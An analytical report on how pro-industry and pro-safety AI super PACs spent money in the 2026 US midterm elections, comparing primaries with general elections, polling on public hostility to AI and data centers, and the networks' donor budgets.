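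Other AI groups did enter contested Senate races. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three Republicans lost. In Kansas, the group bought an ad to help Republican Roger Marshall that openly promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall also lost.

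### South Carolina

Leading the Future preferred safe seats but made one large exception, for Darline Graham. She entered the Senate in July 2026, filling the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and then had to win a Republican primary, a runoff and the general election within a few months. South Carolina is normally safe for Republicans, so the network may have thought it was backing another certain winner when it began supporting her.

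In an August debate, Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her opponent Annie Andrews, a doctor and the Democratic nominee, responded with a nickname for Graham and a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026). The site paired Graham's remarks with complaints about higher electricity and water bills and with local news about a $2.8 billion data center in Spartanburg, where residents had gone to court over it.

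The super PAC money became part of the attack on Graham. Andrews's campaign told voters to "follow the money," saying that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on Graham and naming Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as its donors. A separate group, Government That Works PAC, ran an ad claiming that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign." That claim was imprecise but roughly right, since the donors were technology investors and executives.

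The campaign also made a weaker claim, that one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill giving data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. An article it linked as evidence is about the "Big Beautiful Bill," a tax law that Congress passed in 2025, a year before Graham took office.

Leading the Future responded by spending more. In mid-October, the network's Building the Future, a committee created to support data centers, began advertising for Graham. Andrews had been using data centers against her for weeks, and theirs was the one race where the issue had become central.

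Published totals for Graham differ because they cover different dates, groups and elections.

| Source | Date | Spending for Graham | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Center Darline* | September 28 | Over $1.1M | One super PAC |
| Sledge | To October 26 | About $2.3M (implied) | Leading the Future, general election only |
| Rouhandeh | October 30 | $4.5M | All groups promoting AI, whole cycle |
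| White | November 4 | Nearly $4.1M | AI super PACs, runoff and general election |
| Stan | November 5 | $4.8M | Two Leading the Future super PACs |

Rouhandeh attributes the $4.5 million to third-quarter filings, but those end on September 30, before Building the Future had run an ad, so the figure must include later reports. White's total was published five days after Rouhandeh's but is lower, so timing cannot explain that gap. Most likely, Rouhandeh included additional groups or White's tracker had not yet processed some of the last filings. Stan's figure of $4.8 million is the most recent, and Stan is the most specific about who spent the money.

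None of these sources separates runoff spending from general election spending, but the website allows an estimate. By September 28 Andrews was campaigning against Graham, the Republican nominee, so the runoff was over and accounted for at most the roughly $1.1 million spent by that date. At least $3.7 million of the $4.8 million therefore went to the general election, including at least $1.4 million after October 26, in the last eight days of the race.

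Excluding the runoff could lower Graham's share of the network's general election spending from nearly half to 37%, which would better fit WIRED's description of that spending as mostly on safe seats.

A New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 showed Graham and Andrews tied at 48%. Trump held a rally for Graham in Rock Hill the next day, but Andrews won.

Graham's race showed that an opponent could use the network's support as a line of attack, and that several million dollars of advertising did not save her. It does not show that AI money caused her defeat, though the nickname surely didn't help her. Democrats also took Senate seats that night in states including Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where data centers were not the defining issue in the same way and AI super PACs had spent little or nothing. A national swing large enough to flip Kansas could have flipped South Carolina even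 without the website.

### Colorado and Public First's late spending

Public First entered the general election even later than Building the Future did. Its main contested race was Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in roughly the last two weeks of the campaign.

Manny Rutinel, the Democrat, beat Evans. Larsen's You Can Push Back had spent $977,000 helping Rutinel through the primary, so he had AI safety money behind him in both rounds, though from different groups. White counts Colorado as a win for the safety side and points out that the rest of the industry probably does not share it. It is unclear how much Public First contributed to the result. Evans was a Republican in a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats, and $600,000 of late advertising is a modest sum in such a race.

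Some of the candidates Public First backed in the primaries struggled in November. It had spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win the Republican nomination in Alabama's 2nd district, which the state had redrawn to favor Republicans, but Marques lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures. It had also spent $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts's primary in Nebraska, and Ricketts won an unexpectedly difficult race against the independent Dan Osborn.

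### How the networks took the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. Graham's defeat gives the statement some support, because hers was the contested race in which Leading the Future had spent the most. But Public First had less to do with the result than its statement implies, because it spent so little in the fall. The Republicans it backed also did poorly. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost.

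Leading the Future had been quieter before the vote and did not respond when The Intercept asked about its spending. Its strategy of backing candidates in safe seats protected its win record. White found that AI and crypto super PACs won every race in which their candidate was the clear favorite, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. The safe winners are still useful to a network that wants allies in the next Congress, even if they would have won without its help.

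## The view that public hostility made the networks hold back

Many observers think the networks cut their spending because voters had turned so sharply against AI that the industry's support could hurt a candidate. Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Sledge also argued that outrage over data centers and AI's threat to jobs had soared, and that the super PACs' avoidance of contested races suggested they had noticed. On The Intercept's podcast, Sledge said the super PACs' roughly year-long life cycle had followed the change in public opinion.

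Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, was blunter. He said that "Leading the Future is going dark" and that its biggest backers were walking away, according to Bot Mutiny. But he speaks for a rival group, and his remark does not explain why Public First itself had stayed out of the general election until a few days earlier.

In this view, voters turn against AI and data centers, so support from an AI super PAC becomes a liability for a candidate, and opponents publicize it. The network would then stay out of close races, where the damage could lose its candidate the seat, and spend in safe ones, where losing a few votes does no harm. This fits Leading the Future's fall spending, most of which went to safe seats. There is plenty of evidence that voters soured on AI and that opponents tried to exploit this, but much less that the money lost anyone votes or that fear of losing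 votes drove the network's decisions.

### How far opinion turned

Polls showed public doubts about AI by the spring. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on March 30, found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs and that concern about AI outweighed excitement. Among registered voters in another March poll, reported by Fortune (2026), AI was less popular than President Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which 56% viewed unfavorably. In a September poll covered in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

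Opposition to data centers was more local. Sledge pointed to a Gallup poll showing that Americans oppose having them built in their own area. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a survey of 1,100 likely voters on July 19 and 20, found that resistance was still rising. In the midterms, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. Alhambra, California, and Emporia, Kansas, were among the places that voted on proposed bans.

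These votes are better evidence than a poll, because people had to turn out and decide something. But places that vote on data centers tend to be places where opponents have already organized, so the results are weaker evidence of opinion in the rest of the country. The ballot measures were also only about data centers, which a voter choosing a member of Congress has to weigh against abortion, prices, the president and the party label.

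AI looks much less important on that comparison. When Emerson asked voters for their top issue, 84% named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare, which left 16% for all other issues, including AI. Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026) surveyed 2,400 likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas in late August and let them pick five priorities for Congress. The cost of living (48%) and government corruption (47%) came first, and AI was not among the leading issues it listed.

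However, a Wall Street Journal poll found that 56% of voters called data centers a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. The results probably conflict because the polls asked different kinds of questions. Voters can say data centers matter to them without ranking them above the economy, but they can't do that when asked to name a single top issue. Most voters could therefore have had a view on AI while few based their vote on it.

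The direction of opinion on policy is clearer. On October 30, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported that voters in the two states preferred safety measures to winning the AI race. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, wrote that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation" and that recent incidents of AI systems going rogue had deepened the backlash. In their view, this made Leading the Future's position on preemption untenable. The network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

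### Whether AI money costs a candidate votes

Voters can dislike AI without punishing a candidate for AI money. Critics most often cite a Data for Progress survey as evidence on whether voters would punish a candidate. The polling group questioned more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, all states with close Senate races. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had supported that candidate. A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data center construction (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*).

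Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter money like Leading the Future's, commissioned the survey. The group launched in June with about $5 million and the backing of tech employees and labor unions, according to Slashdot's *New Super PAC Aims to Rally Tech Workers to Help Limit AI*. The results became public around October 8, the date of Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). A day earlier, the group had announced a campaign against AI-backed candidates. The poll was partly a campaign tool, because it could scare candidates away from AI money whether or not it predicted votes.

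The question's wording also matters, and accounts of it differ. Bot Mutiny describes a candidate who "received support" from an AI super PAC, while Landymore describes one who accepted a donation from it. Super PACs cannot donate to candidates, so if the question did mention a donation, respondents were reacting to something that sounds more corrupt than an ad the candidate had no legal part in.

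Even a neutral poll of this kind would probably overstate the effect on votes. The pollster tells every respondent about the money, but many voters never hear of it. The respondents who answer "less likely" can also include people who would switch their vote, people who would disapprove but vote as usual, and people who were never going to support that candidate. People also overestimate their own independence. In Navigator's survey, 74% said that a candidate's values mattered more to them than the candidate's party, yet most partisans vote for their party's nominee in every election.

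Almost any special interest would score badly in isolation, so a comparison with other donors is somewhat more informative. Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said that AI super PACs proved more toxic than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee. But candidates backed by a toxic donor can still win. Maia Hibbett, The Intercept's managing editor, found that AIPAC was still spending heavily in many races and that its candidates won more often than not. Sledge wrote that AIPAC had moved its spending out of public view, which may have kept voters from holding the money against those candidates.

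Even a small effect could matter to a network deciding where to spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of voters hear about the AI money, three-quarters of those dislike it, and one in 30 of those who dislike it switches sides. That is 0.5% of voters, but it shifts the margin by one point because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Several million dollars of advertising might not gain much more than that in a close Senate race. The network would have reason to hold back if it believed its ads would lose even slightly more votes than they won.

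Independent polling on AI money is scarcer. A poll published by POLITICO on May 3 found broad skepticism about the AI and crypto industries, according to an excerpt by Currier (2026). The pollster, Public First, is separate from the super PAC network of the same name. In hypothetical contests, respondents were more likely to choose a candidate backed by groups that wanted strict AI rules than one backed by groups that wanted looser rules, according to Political Bytes (2026).

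That result supports the idea that Leading the Future's backing could hurt a candidate. It also suggests that voters were reacting to the policy the money was buying and would not treat all AI money alike. One weakness it shares with the Guardrails survey is that the pollster supplied the information about the backers.

### Candidates who refused the money or ran against it

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from the San Jose area, provides some of the best evidence that politicians considered the money a liability. Hoodline (2026) reported that in April, child-safety and tech-watchdog groups urged Liccardo and several other members of Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement, while acknowledging that Liccardo had taken no money from the network. The Information later reported that a Liccardo staffer had texted the network that the campaign would accept the endorsement but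 did not want its financial support. Liccardo said that because the network was not spending on the race, "there's nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding.'"

Liccardo had no objection to the network's policy and welcomed its endorsement, but the campaign wanted to avoid its spending. This was a politician's actual decision rather than an answer to a pollster, and it matches the liability argument's prediction, but it is only one case.

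Liccardo had no money to return. A candidate can ask a super PAC to stay away or disown its ads afterward, but cannot make it stop. Campaigners therefore concentrated on public pledges. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* asks politicians to reject the network and lists more than 50 groups in its coalition, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement. Its organizers earlier ran QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. They write on their website that "there's no higher priority than making LTF toxic," using the network's initials.

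Some Democrats wanted to campaign against the networks' spending well before the fall. In May, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the party's best approach to the AI and crypto groups was to "make their spending an issue," Political Bytes reported. Alex Bores did so in New York, and after losing the primary he said that "a handful of oligarchs" had set out to make people afraid to stand up to them and had failed, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The networks' own efforts had helped their critics. Axios wrote after the June primaries that industry-backed groups had spent a year trying to influence the debate over AI and had made it a more visible issue for voters in the process.

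*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), published the day before the New York primary, argued that the crypto industry's political strategy does not work for AI. A likely reason is that few voters had strong feelings about crypto in 2024, so attacks on crypto money had little public hostility to draw on. By contrast, The Information reported that by 2026 voters were blaming AI for job losses and higher electricity prices.

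By October the attacks were organized. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group was targeting Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Hashim and Irwin found that by mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, another new AI safety group, announced $4 million in spending. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Democrats began a $4 million ad campaign late in the month to test anxiety about AI as an issue against Republican incumbents in four swing House districts. Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to look more supportive of AI safety. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

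Several candidates who ran this way won. In Michigan's 7th district, Will Lawrence beat the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, on what In These Times called an "AI accountability platform." The magazine also pointed to Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat friendly to the tech industry, who lost to a progressive, and to two Pennsylvania Republicans, Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan, who had taken large sums from tech executives. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concluded that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races.

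It is hard to tell how much AI affected these results, because Democrats won control of Congress and many Republican incumbents lost regardless of which industries their donors worked in. The swing against Republicans cannot explain Gomez's result, however. *In These Times* also says that six of the eight largest recipients of money from executives at Palantir, a data analytics company, lost their races. But incumbents in trouble tend to raise the most money, so many of the top recipients would probably have lost anyway. Most of these examples also involve direct donations from executives, not super PAC spending.

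There are counterexamples from the primaries. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican congressional primary by 30 points to an opponent who benefited from $877,000 in ads from Leading the Future's side. "I got crushed," Olszewski said, according to News Times (2026). In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

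### Whether hostility explains the networks' choices

Evidence about what Leading the Future's leaders were thinking is thin. The most direct claim comes from an In These Times opinion piece by two campaigners, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, which says that the network pulled back because of concern that its support would hurt candidates. They credit the San Francisco Standard for the claim. They also call Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, its chief executive and wrongly say that he and Joe Lonsdale run the network. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), a short item under the same headline as the Standard's article, quotes an unnamed Democratic bundler (someone who collects donations from others for campaigns) as saying, "They're trying to hide right now." The network could be hiding to protect its candidates, but it could equally be hiding from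 its own donors and their employees.

The network's behavior only partly fits the argument. It favored safe seats, but in South Carolina it increased its spending after the Democratic nominee had made data centers a central issue. If the network had been worried about its own reputation, it would have had strong reason to leave that race.

Leaving a race also does not undo earlier support. Guardrails Alliance still attacked Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina after the network had stopped spending on her, and an opponent can use a spring primary ad as evidence in October. Staying away helps a candidate somewhat by avoiding new headlines, but it could not protect the network's candidates from attacks over its earlier support.

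Super PACs can also get around public hostility to AI by running ads that never mention it. Leading the Future did this widely in the primaries, but its ads against Bores did mention AI. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* described one that accused Bores of giving "dysfunctional bureaucrats" power over AI. Viewers of that ad learned that somebody was spending money to stop AI regulation, which was the point Bores wanted to make. An ad about the border or the cost of living gives an opponent much less material for that argument.

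The network could have run such ads in contested races in the fall, and hostility to AI would have hurt it only if someone else had paid to tell voters who was behind them. Someone probably would have done so in a heavily covered Senate race, but the risk looks modest in many House races, especially as the $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance had spent by mid-October had to cover several districts. Attacking the money could also work with voters who don't dislike AI, since nearly half of the voters in Navigator's survey put corruption among their top priorities. That would make every super PAC a liability to some degree, yet most big ones still spent heavily in the fall.

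Public First is even harder to fit into this view. It campaigns for the regulation that voters say they want, so a backlash against the industry should have encouraged it to spend. The usual answer is that it also has AI company money behind it. Anthropic gave to Public First's nonprofit, and Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also donated, according to the article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI." In San Francisco, the headline *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) referred to Public First Action. An opponent could therefore use Public First's support as easily as Leading the Future's to attack a candidate for taking help from AI companies.

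That may explain some of Public First's caution, but not the size of its cut. POLITICO's hypothetical contests suggest that voters mind money less when it comes from groups that want strict rules, so Public First had less to fear than Leading the Future, yet it made the steeper cut. It also wasn't avoiding attention altogether, since it gave the $3 million for Wiener, a state senator known for AI safety bills, to another super PAC in mid-October, three weeks before the vote.

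## The view that primaries give more influence per dollar

Even if voters had no opinion about AI, both networks would have had good reason to spend most of their money in primaries. They care about a single issue and want allies in both parties, and a group like that can often gain an ally more cheaply in a primary than in a contested general election. This is an inference from how congressional elections work, because the networks have said little about their reasons.

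### Why a primary can be the better buy

In a safe seat, a few thousand primary voters can decide who serves. Adriano Espaillat won 83.5% of the vote in New York's 13th district in the 2024 general election, so no Republican had a realistic chance of replacing him. In June 2026, Darializa Avila Chevalier beat him in the Democratic primary by 2,737 votes out of about 73,000.

Whoever wins such a seat may also keep it for a long time. Jerry Nadler, for example, had served in the House since 1992. A network that helps a new member win a safe seat could have an ally in Congress for decades, whereas in a swing district it may have to spend again two years later to keep its ally in office.

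Primary voters should be easier to sway, because the candidates all belong to the same party. Alex Bores couldn't name a policy disagreement with Micah Lasher when a New Yorker writer asked for one. An Emerson College poll in mid-May, five weeks before their primary, found 32% of likely voters undecided. By contrast, in the late October poll that had South Carolina's Senate nominees tied at 48%, only 4% of voters backed neither.

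The parties' own super PACs mostly stay out of primaries. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* found that eight of the 12 largest outside spenders in House primaries were affiliated with AI, crypto or pro-Israel groups. Think Big ranked fourth, with $8.2 million. Only the two parties' main House super PACs can match this spending, and they save most of their money for battleground districts in the fall.

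Marc Veasey, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told Axios that few voters care about this kind of spending, no matter how much candidates want to campaign on it. If Veasey is right, public hostility did little to limit the networks' spending, but the practical differences between primaries and general elections would still matter.

A contested general election also forces a group to choose between the parties. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws. Republican leaders already favor the idea, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the group will almost certainly need Democrats too. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing," according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

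In a Democratic primary, the network can help a friendly Democrat without taking a seat from Republicans. In South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million trying to keep a Senate seat Republican, but Democrat Annie Andrews won and will now vote on AI bills.

### Dollars per vote in New York and Michigan

Michigan's Senate race is a useful comparison to New York's 12th district. Leading the Future had an obvious opponent in Michigan, the Democratic nominee Abdul El-Sayed, but had stayed out of the race as of October 26.

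In *US Senate race was Michigan's most expensive ever. It wasn't even close*, Schuster (2026) counted about $488 million in disclosed spending in Michigan across the primaries and the general election, $342 million of it from outside groups. About 4.8 million people voted in the general election.

The main spending in the New York primary adds up to about $50 million, though no equally complete total exists. AI groups of all kinds spent $27 million, Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help Lasher, and the candidates' campaigns had spent $12.5 million by June 3. The campaigns' spending in the last three weeks would raise the total somewhat.

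| | New York 12th, Democratic primary | Michigan Senate race |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 107,890 | About 4.8 million |
| Known spending, all sides | About $50M | $488M |
| Known spending per vote | About $460 | About $102 |
| $21.3M per vote | $197 | $4.44 |
| $21.3M as a share of all spending | About 43% | About 4%, if added to the total |

The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. In Michigan, the same amount would have come to less than $5 a vote and been easy to miss among all the other ads. A super PAC affiliated with AIPAC spent more than $12 million against El-Sayed in the final weeks, Schuster reported, but El-Sayed won by seven points.

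But all sides together spent more than four times as much per vote in Manhattan as in Michigan. The primary was attractive because one or two groups could pay for a large part of the whole campaign. That advantage shrank because the networks were on opposite sides, so their spending partly canceled out.

The table also exaggerates the gap between primaries and general elections, because it compares a House district with an entire state. About 188,000 people voted in the general election in New York's 11th district, which includes Staten Island, less than twice the turnout in the 12th district's primary. Spending $21.3 million on that general election would have come to $113 a vote.

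Chris Gober's primary in Texas is a better example of a cheap primary. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing one ad for him, according to The Texas Tribune, and he won the nomination. That amount is less than 0.1% of the disclosed spending in Michigan.

Contested Senate races also drew more advertising in the fall. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), released on October 29, listed Michigan and South Carolina among five states where ad spending had jumped. A network that waited until late October therefore got a smaller share of the advertising for the same money. The Intercept reported that ad spending across all House and Senate races had passed $4 billion. The AI networks' $59.2 million for the whole cycle was about 1.5% of that.

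### How the chance of changing the result affects a dollar's value

Dollars per vote measure how much of a campaign a group can buy, but a group that wants to change who wins also has to consider how close the race is. The value of its spending depends on how much it raises a candidate's chance of winning and how much the group gains if that candidate wins:

value per dollar = (increase in the chance of winning × gain from winning) ÷ cost

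Suppose two candidates are tied in the polls and the final margin follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of *s* points. If the group's ads move the margin by *m* points, they raise its candidate's chance of winning by about 0.4 × *m*/*s*. When one candidate is far ahead, the same ads raise that chance much less, because a near-tie is unlikely.

The table below applies this to $1 million of advertising. The first two columns of numbers are illustrative assumptions, and only the last is calculated.

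| Race | Assumed shift in margin | Assumed standard deviation | Increase in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, candidates level | 2 points | 10 points | 8 percentage points |
| Primary, candidate 17 points ahead | 2 points | 10 points | 1.6 percentage points |
| House general election, level | 0.5 points | 5 points | 4 percentage points |
| Senate general election, level | 0.05 points | 5 points | 0.4 percentage points |
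| House general election, candidate 25 points ahead | 0.5 points | 5 points | Almost none |

On these assumptions, $1 million has 20 times as much effect in a close House primary as in a close Senate general election. A senator is one of 100 and a representative one of 435, so a Senate seat might be worth about four times as much to the group. Even then, the money would be nearly five times as effective in the primary.

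The case against spending on contested House general elections is much weaker. A close primary gives only twice as much influence per dollar, and the two would be equal if $1 million moved the general election margin by one point instead of half a point.

Additional spending in the same race also has diminishing returns. The twentieth million dollars in Manhattan surely moved fewer votes than the first, so a network interested only in results would at some point have done better to spend its next million on a close House race in the fall. The incentives can explain why the networks favored primaries, but not why Leading the Future avoided every contested House race through late October.

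Influence per dollar also depends on how much a group gains by winning. Leading the Future stood to gain little in New York's 12th district, because Lasher also favored regulation. Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the network supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. The network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher version. If the $8 million was mainly a warning to other legislators, a primary in a safe seat was a good place to deliver it, since defeating a Democrat there doesn't endanger the party's hold on the seat.

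### Research on persuasion

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of the authors' own to test how easily campaigns change voters' minds in general elections. In each experiment, a campaign contacted a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of similar voters it had not contacted. The average effect was zero in both the earlier experiments and the new ones.

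The paper's explanation is that the party label already gives voters a strong guide in a general election. The researchers did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters lack that guide. This is the best evidence for the view that the networks' money could have more influence in the spring.

There are exceptions in general elections. In a brief for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) described how Working America, a labor-backed canvassing group, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing targets by polling and intuition. But this approach takes months of preparation and a large canvassing operation, and the AI networks mostly bought ads.

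The nine new experiments tested personal contact, so they are weaker evidence about advertising. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television ads in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, using election results from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president to state treasurer. One method compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where voters were otherwise similar but saw different numbers of ads.

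They found that ads did affect results, and much more so in races below the presidential level. The ads worked mainly by persuading voters, not by bringing more of a candidate's supporters to the polls. This is evidence that general election advertising isn't a waste of money for a group interested in Congress.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because an average effect near zero can be consistent with a small one, and half a point may decide a close race. In the television study, the effect depends on how far one side outadvertises the other. A single group would struggle to change that gap in a Senate race costing nearly $500 million, but could do so much more easily in a House race that gets less attention. The research therefore gives Leading the Future a good reason to have avoided Michigan and a weaker one for not helping Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st district.

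### Why back candidates who will win anyway

None of this explains why a group would spend money on a candidate who is already certain to win. Groups do that to influence how the winner behaves in office and to look powerful.

White argues that AI and crypto super PACs spend on safe races to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their win rates. Safe races are also cheaper. The groups spent $43.9 million on 105 safe contests, or about $418,000 each, compared with about $4.1 million for each competitive one. Crypto money makes up most of those totals, but Leading the Future often spent similar amounts on each safe candidate. For example, it pledged $1.5 million in April for three Republican primaries, Fox News reported.

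Fairshake's record shows how much backing favorites can raise a group's win rate. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its 2026 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Much of such a group's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it, and a politician who sees only the 92% figure may decide that opposing the industry is too risky.

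On The Intercept's podcast, Matt Sledge suggested that the super PACs might be backing safe candidates to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress." He said a few members who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as members who can pass laws. Leading the Future describes a similar aim in more flattering terms. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July that its resources would let it keep building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

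Blocking bills would get Leading the Future only part of what it wants, though. A few allies in Congress could help stop a strict federal law, but state laws would stay in force. Overriding them requires a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Sledge's point fits Public First better, because the group can protect state laws by helping to stop a bill that would override them.

How much loyalty the money buys is also uncertain. The Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's spending can determine whether a new member supports a bill that the PAC's corporate backers oppose. That is most plausible for someone like Gober, because the network paid for much of his advertising. A candidate who was going to win by 25 points has less reason to be grateful, but might still want to keep the network from funding a primary challenger two years later.

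Safe general elections are about as useful as safe primaries for winning friends in Congress, since the result doesn't depend on the money in either. That goal can therefore explain where most of Leading the Future's fall money went, but it does little to explain why the group spent so much less than in the primaries.

In a year with a large swing toward Democrats, winning the primary did not always guarantee winning a seat that had looked safe in the spring. Aaron Flint's race in Montana, for example, was close.

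### What the networks had planned for November

The networks' public statements mostly suggested that they had not decided from the start to concentrate on primaries. When Leading the Future launched, it promised to spend in both primaries and general elections. In April, it said it planned to expand to more races in the coming months, Axios reported. In July, it still had $31.5 million in its main account, and Axios thought the biggest spending might lie ahead.

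These statements are vague enough to fit what happened. "More races" could have meant more primaries, and the network later spent about $10 million on the general election. It had never promised to spend most of its money on the general election or to enter contested races.

Public First had a more definite plan. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that Public First Action would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. At the time, it had backed candidates in 11. Its super PACs spent about $3.6 million from early July to October 26. Spread over the 39 more races needed to reach 50, that would have been about $92,000 a race, far below the $600,000 they put into their main contested race in Colorado.

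Political groups have reasons to exaggerate their spending plans. Politicians who expect heavy spending in the fall may be more careful about opposing a network, and donors like to hear about growth. Leading the Future could benefit from its unspent money as long as candidates believed it might spend it.

But the advantages of primaries were already known in 2025, when both networks formed, and they did not grow suddenly between July and October. Fairshake knew about them in 2024 and still spent heavily that fall. If Carson meant what he said about 50 races, Public First's near absence from the fall campaign must have come from something that changed after July or from a budget that was never large enough for the plan.

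## The view that donors and budgets set the limit

The networks may have run out of money, or their donors may have stopped giving. Their finances differed, so this could be true of one network and not the other. Leading the Future held most of its known money in super PACs, which report their cash to the FEC. Public First held most of its money in its nonprofit, Public First Action, which sent it to the super PACs when they needed it.

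### Public First's super PACs lived from transfer to transfer

Public First's three super PACs together had about $2.8 million at the end of March, according to Axios, and about $2.1 million at the end of June. Between those dates, they paid for nearly all of the campaign for Alex Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent less than $470,000 on Bores by mid-April, but total spending on the campaign eventually reached $13.2 million to $15 million, about two-thirds of what the network had spent on all races by early July.

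Most of that money came from the nonprofit Public First Action. It gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter, Axios reported. The Public First super PAC raised another $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed nearly all of it on.

In early July, Citation Needed showed the three super PACs with $9.2 million raised, $20.8 million spent and nothing left. The tracker was probably missing the spring donations and transfers, because the groups' second-quarter reports were not due until July 15. Including those brings the amount raised to about $22.6 million, more than the groups spent. Subtracting the cash left in June gives spending of $20.5 million, close to the tracker's figure.

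The super PACs therefore spent money about as fast as they received it, and their low balances are a poor measure of what the network could afford. A large fall campaign depended on how much more Public First Action was able and willing to send.

The nonprofit Public First Action was raising plenty of money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on June 30 that $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days. None of that recent money came from Anthropic, which had given only its first $20 million, so other donors had provided more than $60 million. Anthropic's second gift, in July, took the total past $100 million.

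### What Anthropic's restrictions changed

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in two gifts but barred it from using the money in elections, so none of it could go to the fall campaign. One of the gifts was the largest donation the nonprofit is known to have received that summer.

News coverage had described the first gift differently. In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" who support regulation, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gave a similar account. Anthropic's announcement that month mentioned public education and safeguards but no ban on election spending.

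Reporters may have assumed that a gift to a group active in elections was meant for elections, or Anthropic may have settled or clarified the terms later. A restriction added in July could have upset the network's plans for the fall, but the network would already have known about one that had applied since February. In its July statement, Anthropic described how both donations "were made", which supports the earlier date, but by then the company had good reason to distance itself from campaign spending.

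The restriction on Anthropic's gifts had less effect than one would expect from the $40 million. Public First Action also spends money on education and lobbying, so it could use Anthropic's gifts for that work and spend other donors' money on elections. The restriction would limit election spending only if the unrestricted money ran out.

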